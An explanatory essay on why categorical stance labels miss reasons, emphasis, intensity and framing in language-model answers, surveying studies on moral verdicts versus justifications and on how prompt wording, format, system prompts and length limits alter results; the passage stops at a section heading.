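# Measuring stance and framing in language-model outputs beyond categorical labels

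## What a stance label records and what it leaves out

Stance is the position a text takes towards a stated target, such as a policy, a person or an action. Linguists were writing about stance in the 1990s, and detecting it has since become a standard software task. Given a text and a target, the software usually outputs a stance label, a single category from a short list, most often support, oppose and neutral. Researchers now apply these labels to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to learn which side it favors on disputed questions.

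A stance label records whether an answer supports or opposes a policy, and very little else. Two answers can both support a policy but give different reasons, emphasize different parts of the issue and argue with different force. Someone who reads one may come away with a quite different idea of what the dispute is about from someone who reads the other.

### How the labels came about

Researchers have used the word "stance" loosely. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 28 distinct usages in 19 studies from fields including sociolinguistics and philosophy, and observed that most work on detecting stance gives either no formal definition or a very broad one. They distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is generally private. This distinction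 is useful for studying language models because it lets a researcher describe the position a text expresses without claiming that the model believes anything.

Stance also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. Stance exists only relative to a target. A speech praising the American flag supports a bill to ban flag-burning, but it may count as opposition to a bill that would repeal such a ban.

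The flag example comes from Thomas, Pang and Lee (2006), in *Get out the vote*, an early attempt to sort speeches in the US House of Representatives into support and opposition. They used two categories because they labelled each speech with its speaker's later vote, "yea" or "nay", which avoided labelling by hand. They excluded speeches containing the word "amendment" because a member's view of an amendment may differ from their view of the bill.

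Twitter posts have no voting record to label them by, so Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, paid annotators to judge each tweet's stance towards a given target. At least eight annotators answered each question, choosing whether the writer supports the target, opposes it, is neutral towards it, or leaves no clue. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were labelled neutral, so the paper merges the last two options into "neither". That label therefore covers both writers who weighed a question and took a middle position and writers who never addressed it.

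That scheme remains common. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) quotes an earlier survey that gives the categories in the most common task definition as "Favor, Against, Neither", and notes that other schemes have two to four categories. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for Arabic tweets that still used three labels, with "None" covering both unclear and irrelevant tweets. The best systems did well, scoring 0.90 and 0.94 on the two tracks, where 1 means that every supporting and opposing tweet was sorted correctly.

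### Two answers with one label

Suppose a city proposes to charge people for driving into its centre, and someone asks two models whether it should. Both answers below are invented.

Answer A:

> The city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and it should start now. Car exhaust is the main pollutant in those streets. Clean air matters more than the convenience of driving to the door. No child should grow up with damaged lungs because of other people's driving. It is also unfair that residents without cars must live with drivers' noise and fumes.

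Answer B:

> On balance, I think the charge's combined benefits justify introducing it. Transport researchers expect it to make the air in the centre cleaner. Delivery firms say emptier roads would shorten their journeys. Council officials add that the income would pay for more buses.

Any competent labeller marks both texts as support when the target is the charge, and would mark both as oppose if the target were "free access to the centre by car". Mohammad and colleagues point out that rewording a target can flip a label in this way even though the text stays the same.

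| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Stance label | support | support |
| Stated reasons | cleaner air, child health, fairness to non-drivers | cleaner air, shorter journeys, money for buses |
| Sentences that give the answer's own view | 4 | 2 |
| Sentences that state a fact or report others' views | 1 (a fact) | 3 (all reports) |

Many different texts can receive the same stance label. If texts A and B are both labelled "support", the labels show only that both texts support the charge, not how alike they are in other ways. Greater accuracy would not fix this, because even a perfect labeller would give both texts the same label.

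*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models with similar stance accuracy can differ widely in the arguments they identify, a difference that stance scores don't reveal. The researchers gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits. For each comment, each model returned a stance and the main argument in one or two words. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models' average stance accuracy ranged from 92.67% to 95.60%. But one model sorted the comments into 137 different themes on average, and another into 237. The lists of themes from two different models had an average overlap of 0.03, where 0 means no theme in common and 1 means identical lists; one model's lists under reworded instructions overlapped by 0.13. Some of the difference between models is vocabulary,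 since the measure treats "cost" and "expense" as unrelated themes. The study also tested how models read other people's comments, not how they answer questions themselves.

### What goes missing

The most obvious thing a stance label leaves out is the reasons given for the stance. The two answers about the driving charge give five reasons between them and share one, cleaner air. Thomas and colleagues remarked that people trying to persuade may spend more time on evidence than on stating their position, so a label can summarise only the smallest part of a text. Research on models' moral judgements has also found that verdicts and reasons do not always correspond. However, the reasons stated in an answer may not be what produced its verdict.

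A stance label leaves out conditions as well as reasons. An answer that supports the charge only if disabled drivers are exempt would most likely get the same label as Answer A. Albalawi and colleagues say similar conditional support in tweets about women driving may have helped make that target harder for the competing systems, but their results cannot confirm this.

Even a complete list of an answer's reasons would not show its emphasis, which is how much space and detail it gives to different aspects, people and sides, and in what order. Both answers mention cleaner air, but Answer A gives it two of its five sentences and then discusses the people who breathe the dirty air, while Answer B gives it one sentence and then discusses the roads.

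A stance label also leaves out intensity, or how strongly a text takes its side. "It should start now" and "worth introducing" both express support, but at different strengths. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) note in *Stay Tuned* that most tests of stance detection use categories, which limits comparisons of strength; a continuous score lets researchers rank statements and compare groups more finely.

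Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, found large differences of this kind among models on the same side. They had eleven open models write news headlines on political topics, then measured whether each model's headlines were closer to those it wrote when told to support a position or to those it wrote when told to oppose it. On same-sex marriage, two versions of Meta's Llama 2 both scored as supportive, but the larger scored 23 and the smaller 3.3. The two scores are not strictly comparable because each model supplied its own reference headlines, and headlines by models of that generation are a narrow sample of what models write now. A simpler count also showed a gap, with the larger model mentioning the legalisation of same-sex marriage in 32% of its relevant output and the smaller in 15%.

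How easily annotators identify a stance does not show how strong it is. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of political stance in prompts and responses, points out that a prompt whose stance every annotator identifies may still be milder than one whose stance half of them miss. Answer B, for example, is mild, even though nobody could mistake which side it takes.

The speaker's commitment, meaning whether a text presents a view as its own or reports that somebody else holds it, is easier to overlook. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) tests this difference by asking models in one condition what experts generally think and in another for their own position. It sorts sentences into three classes: the speaker's own stance or value judgement, even when hedged; facts, citations and reports of others' views; and filler. Neither invented answer has any filler.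 Four sentences in Answer A express the speaker's own stance, and the other states a fact. Answer B expresses the speaker's own stance only at the beginning and the end, and the rest reports what researchers, firms and officials expect.

Hedging differs from reporting. "On balance, I think" is cautious but still introduces the speaker's own view, whereas a report of someone else's view can be forceful without committing the speaker to anything. Stance labels can erase the distinction between a speaker's own view and a reported one. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to label a tweet as support if it only echoed someone else's favourable stance and gave no other clue to the writer's own. If the first and last sentences of Answer B were removed, it would probably still be labelled support under that rule, though it would no longer contain the speaker's own view.

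### Framing

Much of the difference between the two answers falls under framing, a term from the study of political communication. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that most later work cites, which is that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral evaluation or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, and a writer can make an aspect salient by where they place it, by repeating it or by linking it to familiar symbols. A frame is then an aspect of the issue, such as cost, health or fairness, that a text selects and makes prominent.

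Of Entman's four functions, the stance label records only the recommended remedy, which is the same in Answers A and B. The answers differ on the other three. In Answer A, the problem is harm to people who did not cause it, the cause is other people's driving, and the moral judgement is explicit. Answer B frames the issue in terms of practical benefits and contains no moral judgement of drivers.

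Entman argues that a frame's omissions matter too, because readers can hardly weigh an alternative view of a problem if they never encounter it. Answer A doesn't mention buses, Answer B doesn't mention children, and neither mentions people who cannot afford the charge. A list of the reasons they give would not reveal that last omission. Entman also complained that coders often add up the positive and negative messages in a text without measuring how salient each one is, and the same criticism applies to counting stance labels.

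Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing. Emphasis framing directs attention to some relevant considerations over others, while equivalency framing puts the same information in different but logically equivalent words, such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment". The best-known experiment on equivalency framing, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerned a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 would die.

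The invented answers A and B differ by emphasis framing, since they bring up different consequences of the charge. An equivalence pair would word the same fact in two ways, such as "the charge would keep one car in four out of the centre" and "three cars in four would still drive in". A coding scheme that records which aspects an answer mentions will separate A from B, but it will put both sentences about the cars under traffic. Researchers have to compare the wording of the two sentences to detect the difference.

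The boundary between equivalence and emphasis frames is less clear than their definitions suggest. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, points out that logically equivalent statements can convey different information, because a speaker's choice of wording hints at the speaker's position. Someone who says two-thirds of voters favour a policy may well favour it too.

Human opinion offers a close parallel to the two answers. Druckman describes a study by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders in which white Americans read about affirmative action described either as an undeserved advantage for black people or as reverse discrimination against white people. They opposed it under both frames. Under the first, their opposition depended largely on racial considerations such as prejudice, and under the second, on how far they felt their own interests were threatened. A poll that recorded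 only "oppose" would have missed this difference. Entman warned, however, that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anybody.

### When a label is enough

A label is often enough for counting positions. Reasons and tone are a distraction when the question is how many of a thousand answers support the driving charge, or whether a model changes sides when asked the same question in another language. Griswold and colleagues list such uses, including tracking news media's positions on political topics. The count still depends on a fixed target and a clear rule for which answers to label neutral.

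Advice is different because a resident deciding how to vote on the charge needs considerations to weigh, and Answer A would give them no information about journey times or buses. The same is true of explanation, where the user asked only for the reasons. A persuasive text might change a mind through its choice of aspects and the force of its wording, so a study of persuasion that keeps only the label discards what it set out to examine.

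A stance label also leaves out reasons that can help predict how a model will respond to a new case. If every car in the city became electric, Answer A would lose its argument about exhaust and keep little except part of its point about noise. Answer B would lose one reason and keep two, because electric cars would still fill the roads and their drivers would still pay. The stated reasons suggest that the first model would drop its support sooner than the second, while the shared label gives no grounds for expecting a difference. This prediction could be wrong, since the stated reasons may not be what drives each model's verdict, but it can be tested by putting the new case to both models.

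## Evidence that the same verdict can rest on different reasons

The two invented answers about the driving charge reach the same verdict for mostly different reasons, but they aren't evidence about real models. There is less evidence from real models than one might expect, because many researchers examine only the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Researchers tested the models' verdicts in all but one of those papers, but asked for any justification in only 33.

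The cleanest test compares the reasons given in answers that reach the same verdict on the same question. Several recent studies measure both verdicts and reasons, but most don't restrict the comparison this way, which limits what they can prove.

### Moral judgements on 500 short cases

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge the same 500 moral cases and give reasons for their judgements. They took 100 cases from each of the five parts of ETHICS, an existing set of test questions about morality. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case. The seven models were three commercial systems that the researchers call frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open ones.

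People and models chose their reasons from the same fixed lists. In the commonsense part, anyone who judged an action morally wrong picked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. In the deontology part, each case pairs a duty with an excuse for not doing it. Participants decided whether the excuse was reasonable and then classified the case as "impossible to fulfil", "irrelevant", "morally right" or "morally wrong". In the justice part, they mostly chose between "deserved" and "not deserved". The other two parts collected reasons as free text, which the researchers left for later analysis, so the results on reasons cover 300 of the 500 cases.

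The frontier models matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, and the open models in 78.5% to 85.9%. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, so on verdicts alone a frontier model looks much like another annotator.

The reasons matched far less well. In the commonsense part, the overlap between the principles a person chose and those a model chose averaged 0.350 out of 1. (This is Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose.)

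In one deontology case, all three annotators and all the models rejected an excuse, but not all for the same reason. Somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver says no, because the car is stolen. Two of the annotators marked this excuse "irrelevant", since stealing a car doesn't affect whether its driver owes the toll, while every model marked it "morally wrong". Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models were evaluating the theft, while the annotators were evaluating the link between the excuse and the duty to pay.

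The difference could matter in a new case. If the driver had said the car was a birthday present, the excuse would be just as irrelevant but would involve no wrongdoing to object to.

The same shift appears in the deontology part. Annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of their choices), while frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time and open models 55.8%. The principle annotators named most often was promise-keeping (26.9%), which the models named much less, preferring harm, respect and justice. In the commonsense part, annotators and models both named harm most often. But respect made up 25.7% of the frontier models' choices and 18.4% of the annotators', who more often named promise-keeping and truthfulness.

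### Annotators also differ among themselves

The annotators' overlap with one another was only 0.420, so an overlap of 0.350 is not as low as it sounds. The table shows the results for all four kinds of reason that Machidon and colleagues scored. The first two rows show overlap between sets of principles, and the last two show how often a pair made the same single choice.

| Kind of reason | Between annotators | Between annotators and models | Between frontier models |
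|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Classification, deontology cases | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In every row of the table, people agreed with each other more than with the models, by between 0.03 and 0.10. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement also exists between people. The gap is smallest for the deontology principles, where agreement was 0.265 among the annotators and 0.235 between people and models. Machidon and colleagues single out these principles as the strongest divergence because 0.235 is the lowest figure for people and models.

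The overlap of 0.350 pools all the included models, whereas the 88% to 89% agreement on verdicts covers only the frontier models. The human baseline comes from five people with a broadly Central European background. A more varied group might overlap less than 0.420, which would further shrink the gap between humans and models.

The last column seems more striking, because it shows that frontier models from three different companies chose the same principles as one another much more often than the annotators did. A user who consulted all three about a moral question might take their shared reasons for independent confirmation, though a group of people would have offered a wider range of reasons.

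Research on human annotators also suggests that some matching labels will rest on different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) uses the term "within-label variation" for cases in which people choose the same label but explain it differently, in a standard task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted annotators' explanations on this task into eight kinds of reasoning. When four annotators all chose the same label, their average agreement on the kind of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When their labels split three ways, it fell to 0.50 in the first and 0.54 in the second. Annotators who shared a label therefore tended to share a kind of reasoning, but only loosely, and hardly at all in the second dataset.

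A person can also keep the same label but change their reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared 850 pairs of explanations from annotators who did this task with the evidence as text and again with it as an image. In 391 pairs, the annotator clearly kept the label and the reasons could be compared. The reason changed in 157 of those pairs (40%). This is not a general rate, because the researchers had picked items on which the pattern of disagreement differed between text and image.

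People often reach the same verdict for different reasons, so when a model and a person do, that is not in itself a sign that something is wrong with the model.

### Whether the verdicts matched

Machidon and colleagues say that models choose reasons in different proportions than people do, even when the models' verdicts match the human majority's. Their main comparison doesn't isolate those cases, because the formula for each reason's share counts every choice of that reason within a part of the test, whether or not the verdicts agree. Some of the difference in reasons may therefore come from disagreement about the verdict.

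In one of the paper's examples, a seller says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable and chose "deserved" as their reason, while the frontier models found it unreasonable. A model that then chooses "not deserved" is mostly restating its different verdict. Frontier models disagreed with the majority on 12% to 18% of justice cases, and "deserved" made up 44.0% of their reasons, compared with 52.0% of the annotators'. That gap could come entirely from the cases where the verdicts differed.

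Disagreements over the verdict are less likely to account for the shift in the deontology part, because the frontier models disagreed with the majority on only 6% to 12% of those cases. The annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, so their share for "morally wrong" was at least 19 percentage points below the frontier models' 57.0%. The shift also appears under a shared verdict in the toll-booth case and in one where someone refuses to walk a dog soon because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators called that excuse irrelevant, while several models rejected it as morally wrong. But the researchers chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how many others were like them. Recalculating the shares using only cases with matching verdicts would show how much of the shift remains.

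This objection applies less to a comparison between Claude and Gemini. They matched the human majority on 88.9% and 88.7% of cases, so a score for verdicts would not have separated them. But Gemini's distribution of reasons was substantially further from the annotators' than Claude's was.

The lack of matched verdicts matters more in Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026), *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*. They took 544 opinion questions, such as whether free university education benefits a state's economy, and collected up to 100 pages per question from each of Google and Bing. They also put ten versions of each question, half of them negated, to small ChatGPT and Gemini models and asked for a stance and a justification. The two chatbots' average stances correlated at 0.75 to 0.76 across questions, where 1 would mean they rose and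 fell together exactly. The correlation between a chatbot and a search engine was only 0.34 to 0.47.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then sorted the justifications into appeals to facts, practical consequences and moral values. The chatbots relied overwhelmingly on facts, while the web pages mixed all three. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated these proportions from all the justifications, regardless of stance. Since the stances differed too, the result cannot show that chatbots and web pages give different reasons when they agree. We should also expect some extra variety on the web, because a hundred pages have many authors. The chatbots' stances were also unreliable. ChatGPT answered "support" both before and after the researchers negated the question on more than a third of the questions in one of the two sets.

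*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how clinicians and LLM judges, which are language models instructed to label or score other texts, assessed chatbot answers to patients' questions. The assessments covered whether each answer left out something important for safety. In 8,725 comparisons, the clinician and the judge both labelled the answer incomplete. They cited the same core omission in 24.6% of these, partly overlapping ones in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician listed a missing warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

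Differing verdicts cannot explain this result, but luck might explain much of it. The judges were barely better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, and a judge that is right by accident will seldom give the clinician's reason. The coding may also be a problem, because GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched and had also served as one of the judges. The main results include no figure for how often two clinicians would cite the same omission. The study shows that a shared verdict can hide different reasons, but its percentages probably don't apply to models whose verdicts closely match the experts'.

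### One model and two ways of answering

A single model can also give different reasons for the same verdict. Many current models can answer at once or first work through a problem in a "thinking" mode. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios in both modes, three times each. The models had to choose one of two verdicts and name the ethical framework behind it from six options, including utilitarian (judging by consequences) and deontological (judging by duties).

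Madur took the majority of the three runs in each mode. Switching modes changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named framework on 9% to 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the verdict changed on one scenario and the framework on nine. Even if the scenario with the changed verdict was one of those nine, the other eight kept their verdict under a different framework. The same subtraction gives a minimum of between five and eleven such scenarios for each of the other four models.

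Thinking changed a model's framework more often than its verdict, but this may partly reflect the number of options, since the model chose among six frameworks and only two verdicts. Repetition also produced changes of similar size. When Madur asked the same model the same question again in the same mode, the framework varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on 0 to 7. This within-model variation could account for much of the apparent effect of thinking.

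Those repeated runs are still useful evidence that verdicts and reasons can vary separately. In the setting where the framework varied on 22 scenarios, the verdict varied on at most 7, so on at least 15 scenarios the model gave the same verdict every time but named more than one framework for it.

A framework's name gives only limited information about the reason behind a verdict. Madur compared the names with keywords in the reasoning that the companies make visible. The two matched in at least 90% of usable cases for three models, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is based on only 25 of its 286 records because the others contained none of the keywords.

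### Different verdicts with similar reasons

Treating a model's verdict as even a rough summary of its reasons is hard to defend, because the verdict itself can change with the language of the question. In *One Model, Many Morals*, since revised to cover 13 open models, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements differed by language. On dilemmas with human judgements collected separately in each language, the models' score for matching those judgements was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores also varied on translated dilemmas, which used the same human judgements as the reference in every language.

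The explanations varied less. An LLM judge scored those of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarian reasoning had the largest share in five of the six languages, between 0.38 and 0.56, while duty-based reasoning had the largest share in Hindi. An expert checked the judge's scoring of 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi.

These are averages for whole languages, so they do not show the same dilemma receiving opposite verdicts for the same reason. "Utilitarian" is also a very broad description. One answer might support the driving charge because the air would be cleaner, and another might oppose it because shops would close, and both would count as utilitarian. Farid and colleagues found convergence in the type of reasoning, but the particular reasons could still differ widely.

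*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern where the verdicts are choices of action in a crisis. The study gave six models the briefings and menus of options from four exercises that student groups at US universities had played, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and about 16% to 33% in the second. Agreement among the models was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

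Models that recommended different actions explained them in much the same terms. GPT-4o coded the frames, and for every model the most common main frame was stability and de-escalation, at roughly 34% to 38%. Economic considerations came next at 17% to 21%, followed by cooperation between states and institutions at 12% to 16%.

The second-round figures need caution because the models matched the students' choices almost exactly as often as random choices would have, which was 17% to 33% of the time on menus of three to six options. The students also made their second choices after discussing the first-round results, whereas the published prompt asks a model for both rounds together. Solopova and colleagues coded only the models' explanations, so their results don't show whether the students framed their choices differently. Their definition of the leading frame includes both deterrence and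 restraint, so an explanation for sending warships and one for holding back could both fall under it. This would make the models' reasoning look more uniform than it was.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found even greater uniformity with a different scheme. They had 13 models respond to six classic moral dilemmas and used an LLM judge to place each response on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of responses, and the average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. For most models, the stage of reasoning broadly matched the chosen action, but several mid-sized models gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers associated with lower stages. I would be wary of relying on that last result, if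 only because Kohlberg's stages classify how people argue, and people at the same stage can defend opposite actions.

Hong and colleagues describe two human annotators who both reasoned that a text did not mention the thing in question. One concluded that the text did not settle whether the claim was true, and the other concluded that the text contradicted it.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that the quality of a model's reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision.

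Researchers have to measure verdicts and reasons separately, because neither reliably indicates the other. To claim that two models reach the same verdict for different reasons, they also have to compare answers with matching verdicts and show that the reasons differ more than they do between two people or between two runs of one model.

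## Collecting answers that can fairly be compared

To find out whether two models support the driving charge for different reasons, a researcher has to ask both the same question under the same conditions. Otherwise, differences between their answers may come from how the question was asked. Small changes in a prompt (the text a model receives) can alter the reasons, the length and quite often the verdict.

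### The question set

Many studies of political stance borrow questionnaires written for people, so that models' answers can be compared with those voters or politicians have already given. But a model's position on a questionnaire may not carry over to a concrete decision. It might favour "less traffic in cities" but oppose a particular congestion charge. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models 67 policy questions from a Swiss election questionnaire and a set of concrete referendum questions. The models gave progressive answers to the questionnaire but centrist ones to the referendum questions.

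Requests modelled on real chats, such as those in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, are closer to what users type. They may reveal the user's own opinion, which can also affect the answer.

Questions are hard to word neutrally. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, wrote neutral versions of their multiple-choice and open questions but not of their yes/no questions, because a yes/no question has to name one of the two options. Their questions have right answers, in fields such as law and medicine, but a stance question such as "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?" has the same problem. An easy check is to also ask the opposite question, "Should the city keep entry free?", and see whether the answer reverses, as it should.

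Politically loaded terms in a question can change which side a model supports. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed ones. Across all ten models, the average shift was 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

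Including a political claim in the question, such as one about pressure on public services, shifted answers by 1.14 points. Those questions were separate statements rather than matched pairs, so the models may partly have been agreeing with the claim. The charged terms aren't exact synonyms either, since "illegal" implies something that "undocumented" does not. Still, a study that asked one model about a "congestion charge" and another about a "tax on drivers" could easily mistake an effect of wording for a difference between models.

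Each question also needs a fresh conversation, because earlier answers could affect later ones. In *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) tested three models with web search in 1,180 conversations, each with about 15 questions that pushed toward opposite stances. GPT-4o-mini changed its stance about nine times per conversation and Gemini 2.5 Flash about twice. These are older models, and the researchers designed the questions to provoke changes, so an ordinary list of proposals would probably cause fewer.

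### Forced choice or open answer

A model can either pick its verdict from a list, which is called a forced choice, or write an open answer that somebody labels afterwards. Forced choices are easy to count, but they can produce verdicts that the model would not have given in an open answer. Researchers disagree about how forced choices affect the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices became closer to random after corrections for the order and labelling of the options, another in which cultural effects were stronger without fixed options, and a third that found the formats fairly consistent.

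Moral judgements provide some of the clearest evidence that a model's verdict depends on how it is elicited. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. In the main study, the models gave a verdict before a one-paragraph explanation.

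The researchers then tried three other protocols on 1,200 posts, most of them slightly reworded. In one, the model gave its explanation before its verdict. In another, the instructions were moved into the system prompt, which a developer writes and the model receives before the user's message. In the last, the model received only the post, and a separate model labelled the verdict in its free-form reply. Agreement between the structured protocols was 67.6%, and 35.7% of cases (one model judging one post) had the same verdict under all three.

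The table shows how often verdicts on the 100 posts that had not been reworded differed from those given under the main study's protocol. The first row gives the share of posts on which a model gave different verdicts when asked three times in the same way.

| Change in protocol | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
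| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions, free reply | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

The 35.7% probably understates the models' stability, because the labelling of the free replies was unreliable. In a sample of 59 replies, two people agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, but they agreed with the labelling model only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. The model labelled 40% of replies as having no verdict, while the two people did so for 15% to 19%. When the free replies are excluded, 64.8% of verdicts on the 100 unaltered posts stayed the same across all three structured protocols, including the original one.

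The choice of posts also affects how often verdicts change. Blaming only the other party was the most stable verdict and made up 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection, but the researchers limited it to a quarter of the protocol sample. Verdicts on ordinary posts would probably change less often. The repeated runs in the table's first row used the full collection, so the gap between that row and the others is somewhat too wide.

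Labelling errors cannot explain all of the change. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% in the original protocol to 9.2% in free replies, and the labelling model was much better at the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered reassurance and practical advice.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, address this problem by asking a model about each post in seven ways. Their dataset, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 social media posts by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries. Five multiple-choice prompts ask whether the model agrees with a post's position, supports it, favours it, is aligned with it or finds it compatible. The other two prompts ask for a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany a repost. An LLM judge labels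 the stance of those two texts, and human checkers found it correct on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. With so few examples, its true accuracy on comments could plausibly be from 64% to 90%.

A multiple-choice stance counts only if at least four of the five answers agree and none takes the opposite side. The researchers then compare it with the stances in the reply and the comment, and discard the case if the three include both support and opposition or if no two match. In a check on 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B, the multiple-choice rule alone removed 540. All three stances matched in only 714 of the remaining 1,460.

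Methods can disagree even when the model hasn't changed sides. Osman and colleagues closely examined 30 disagreements, which involved 90 answers. The judge had mislabelled three of the answers, but 22 expressed only weak or qualified agreement or disagreement, ten missed the post's main point and nine cited too little information.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also compared multiple-choice and open answers. For the seven open-weight models, the two fell on the same side in 70.6% of matched cases. Labelling could account for much of the mismatch, because any two of the three LLM judges that scored the open answers agreed on the category only 70.2% to 78.1% of the time. Loaded terms reversed 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open ones. Multiple choice therefore looks more sensitive to loaded terms, but the margin is uncertain because the open figure ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending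 on the judge.

A study of reasons should rely mainly on open-ended answers, because an explanation written after a forced verdict may only justify that verdict. Forced-choice questions are still useful as a check when asked in a separate conversation.

### The system prompt

As the table shows, moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical, but the printed system-prompt version is more condensed, so the change in position may not explain the whole effect. A set-up can affect one model's verdicts much more than another's, and comparing the two models would then show a difference caused by the set-up.

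The simplest precaution is to leave the system prompt empty or give every model the same short one, then repeat a sample of questions with a second system prompt. Instructions about tone need particular care. Telling both models to "be balanced" would push each to mention drawbacks of the driving charge, which could hide the difference the researcher is looking for.

### The length limit

Short answers have room for fewer reasons. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models about 28 disputed topics under five different word limits and with no limit, then checked the answers against a list of 243 arguments. Every model included more of the arguments as the limit rose.

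Models given the same word limit write answers of very different lengths. When asked to stay within 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190 and Grok 4 averaged 107. Every model also wrote between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much under a 1,000-word limit as with no limit, apparently treating the limit as a target.

The invented answers about the driving charge show how a word limit can change a count of reasons. Answer A gives three reasons in 63 words, and Answer B gives three in 43. Under a 50-word limit, the first model would have to shorten Answer A. Cutting its last sentence would bring it to 48 words but remove the point about fairness to non-drivers, leaving two reasons against Answer B's three. Answer A would then look narrower only because it uses more words for each reason. Researchers can guard against this by recording actual word counts and comparing answers of similar length.

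### The number of repeats

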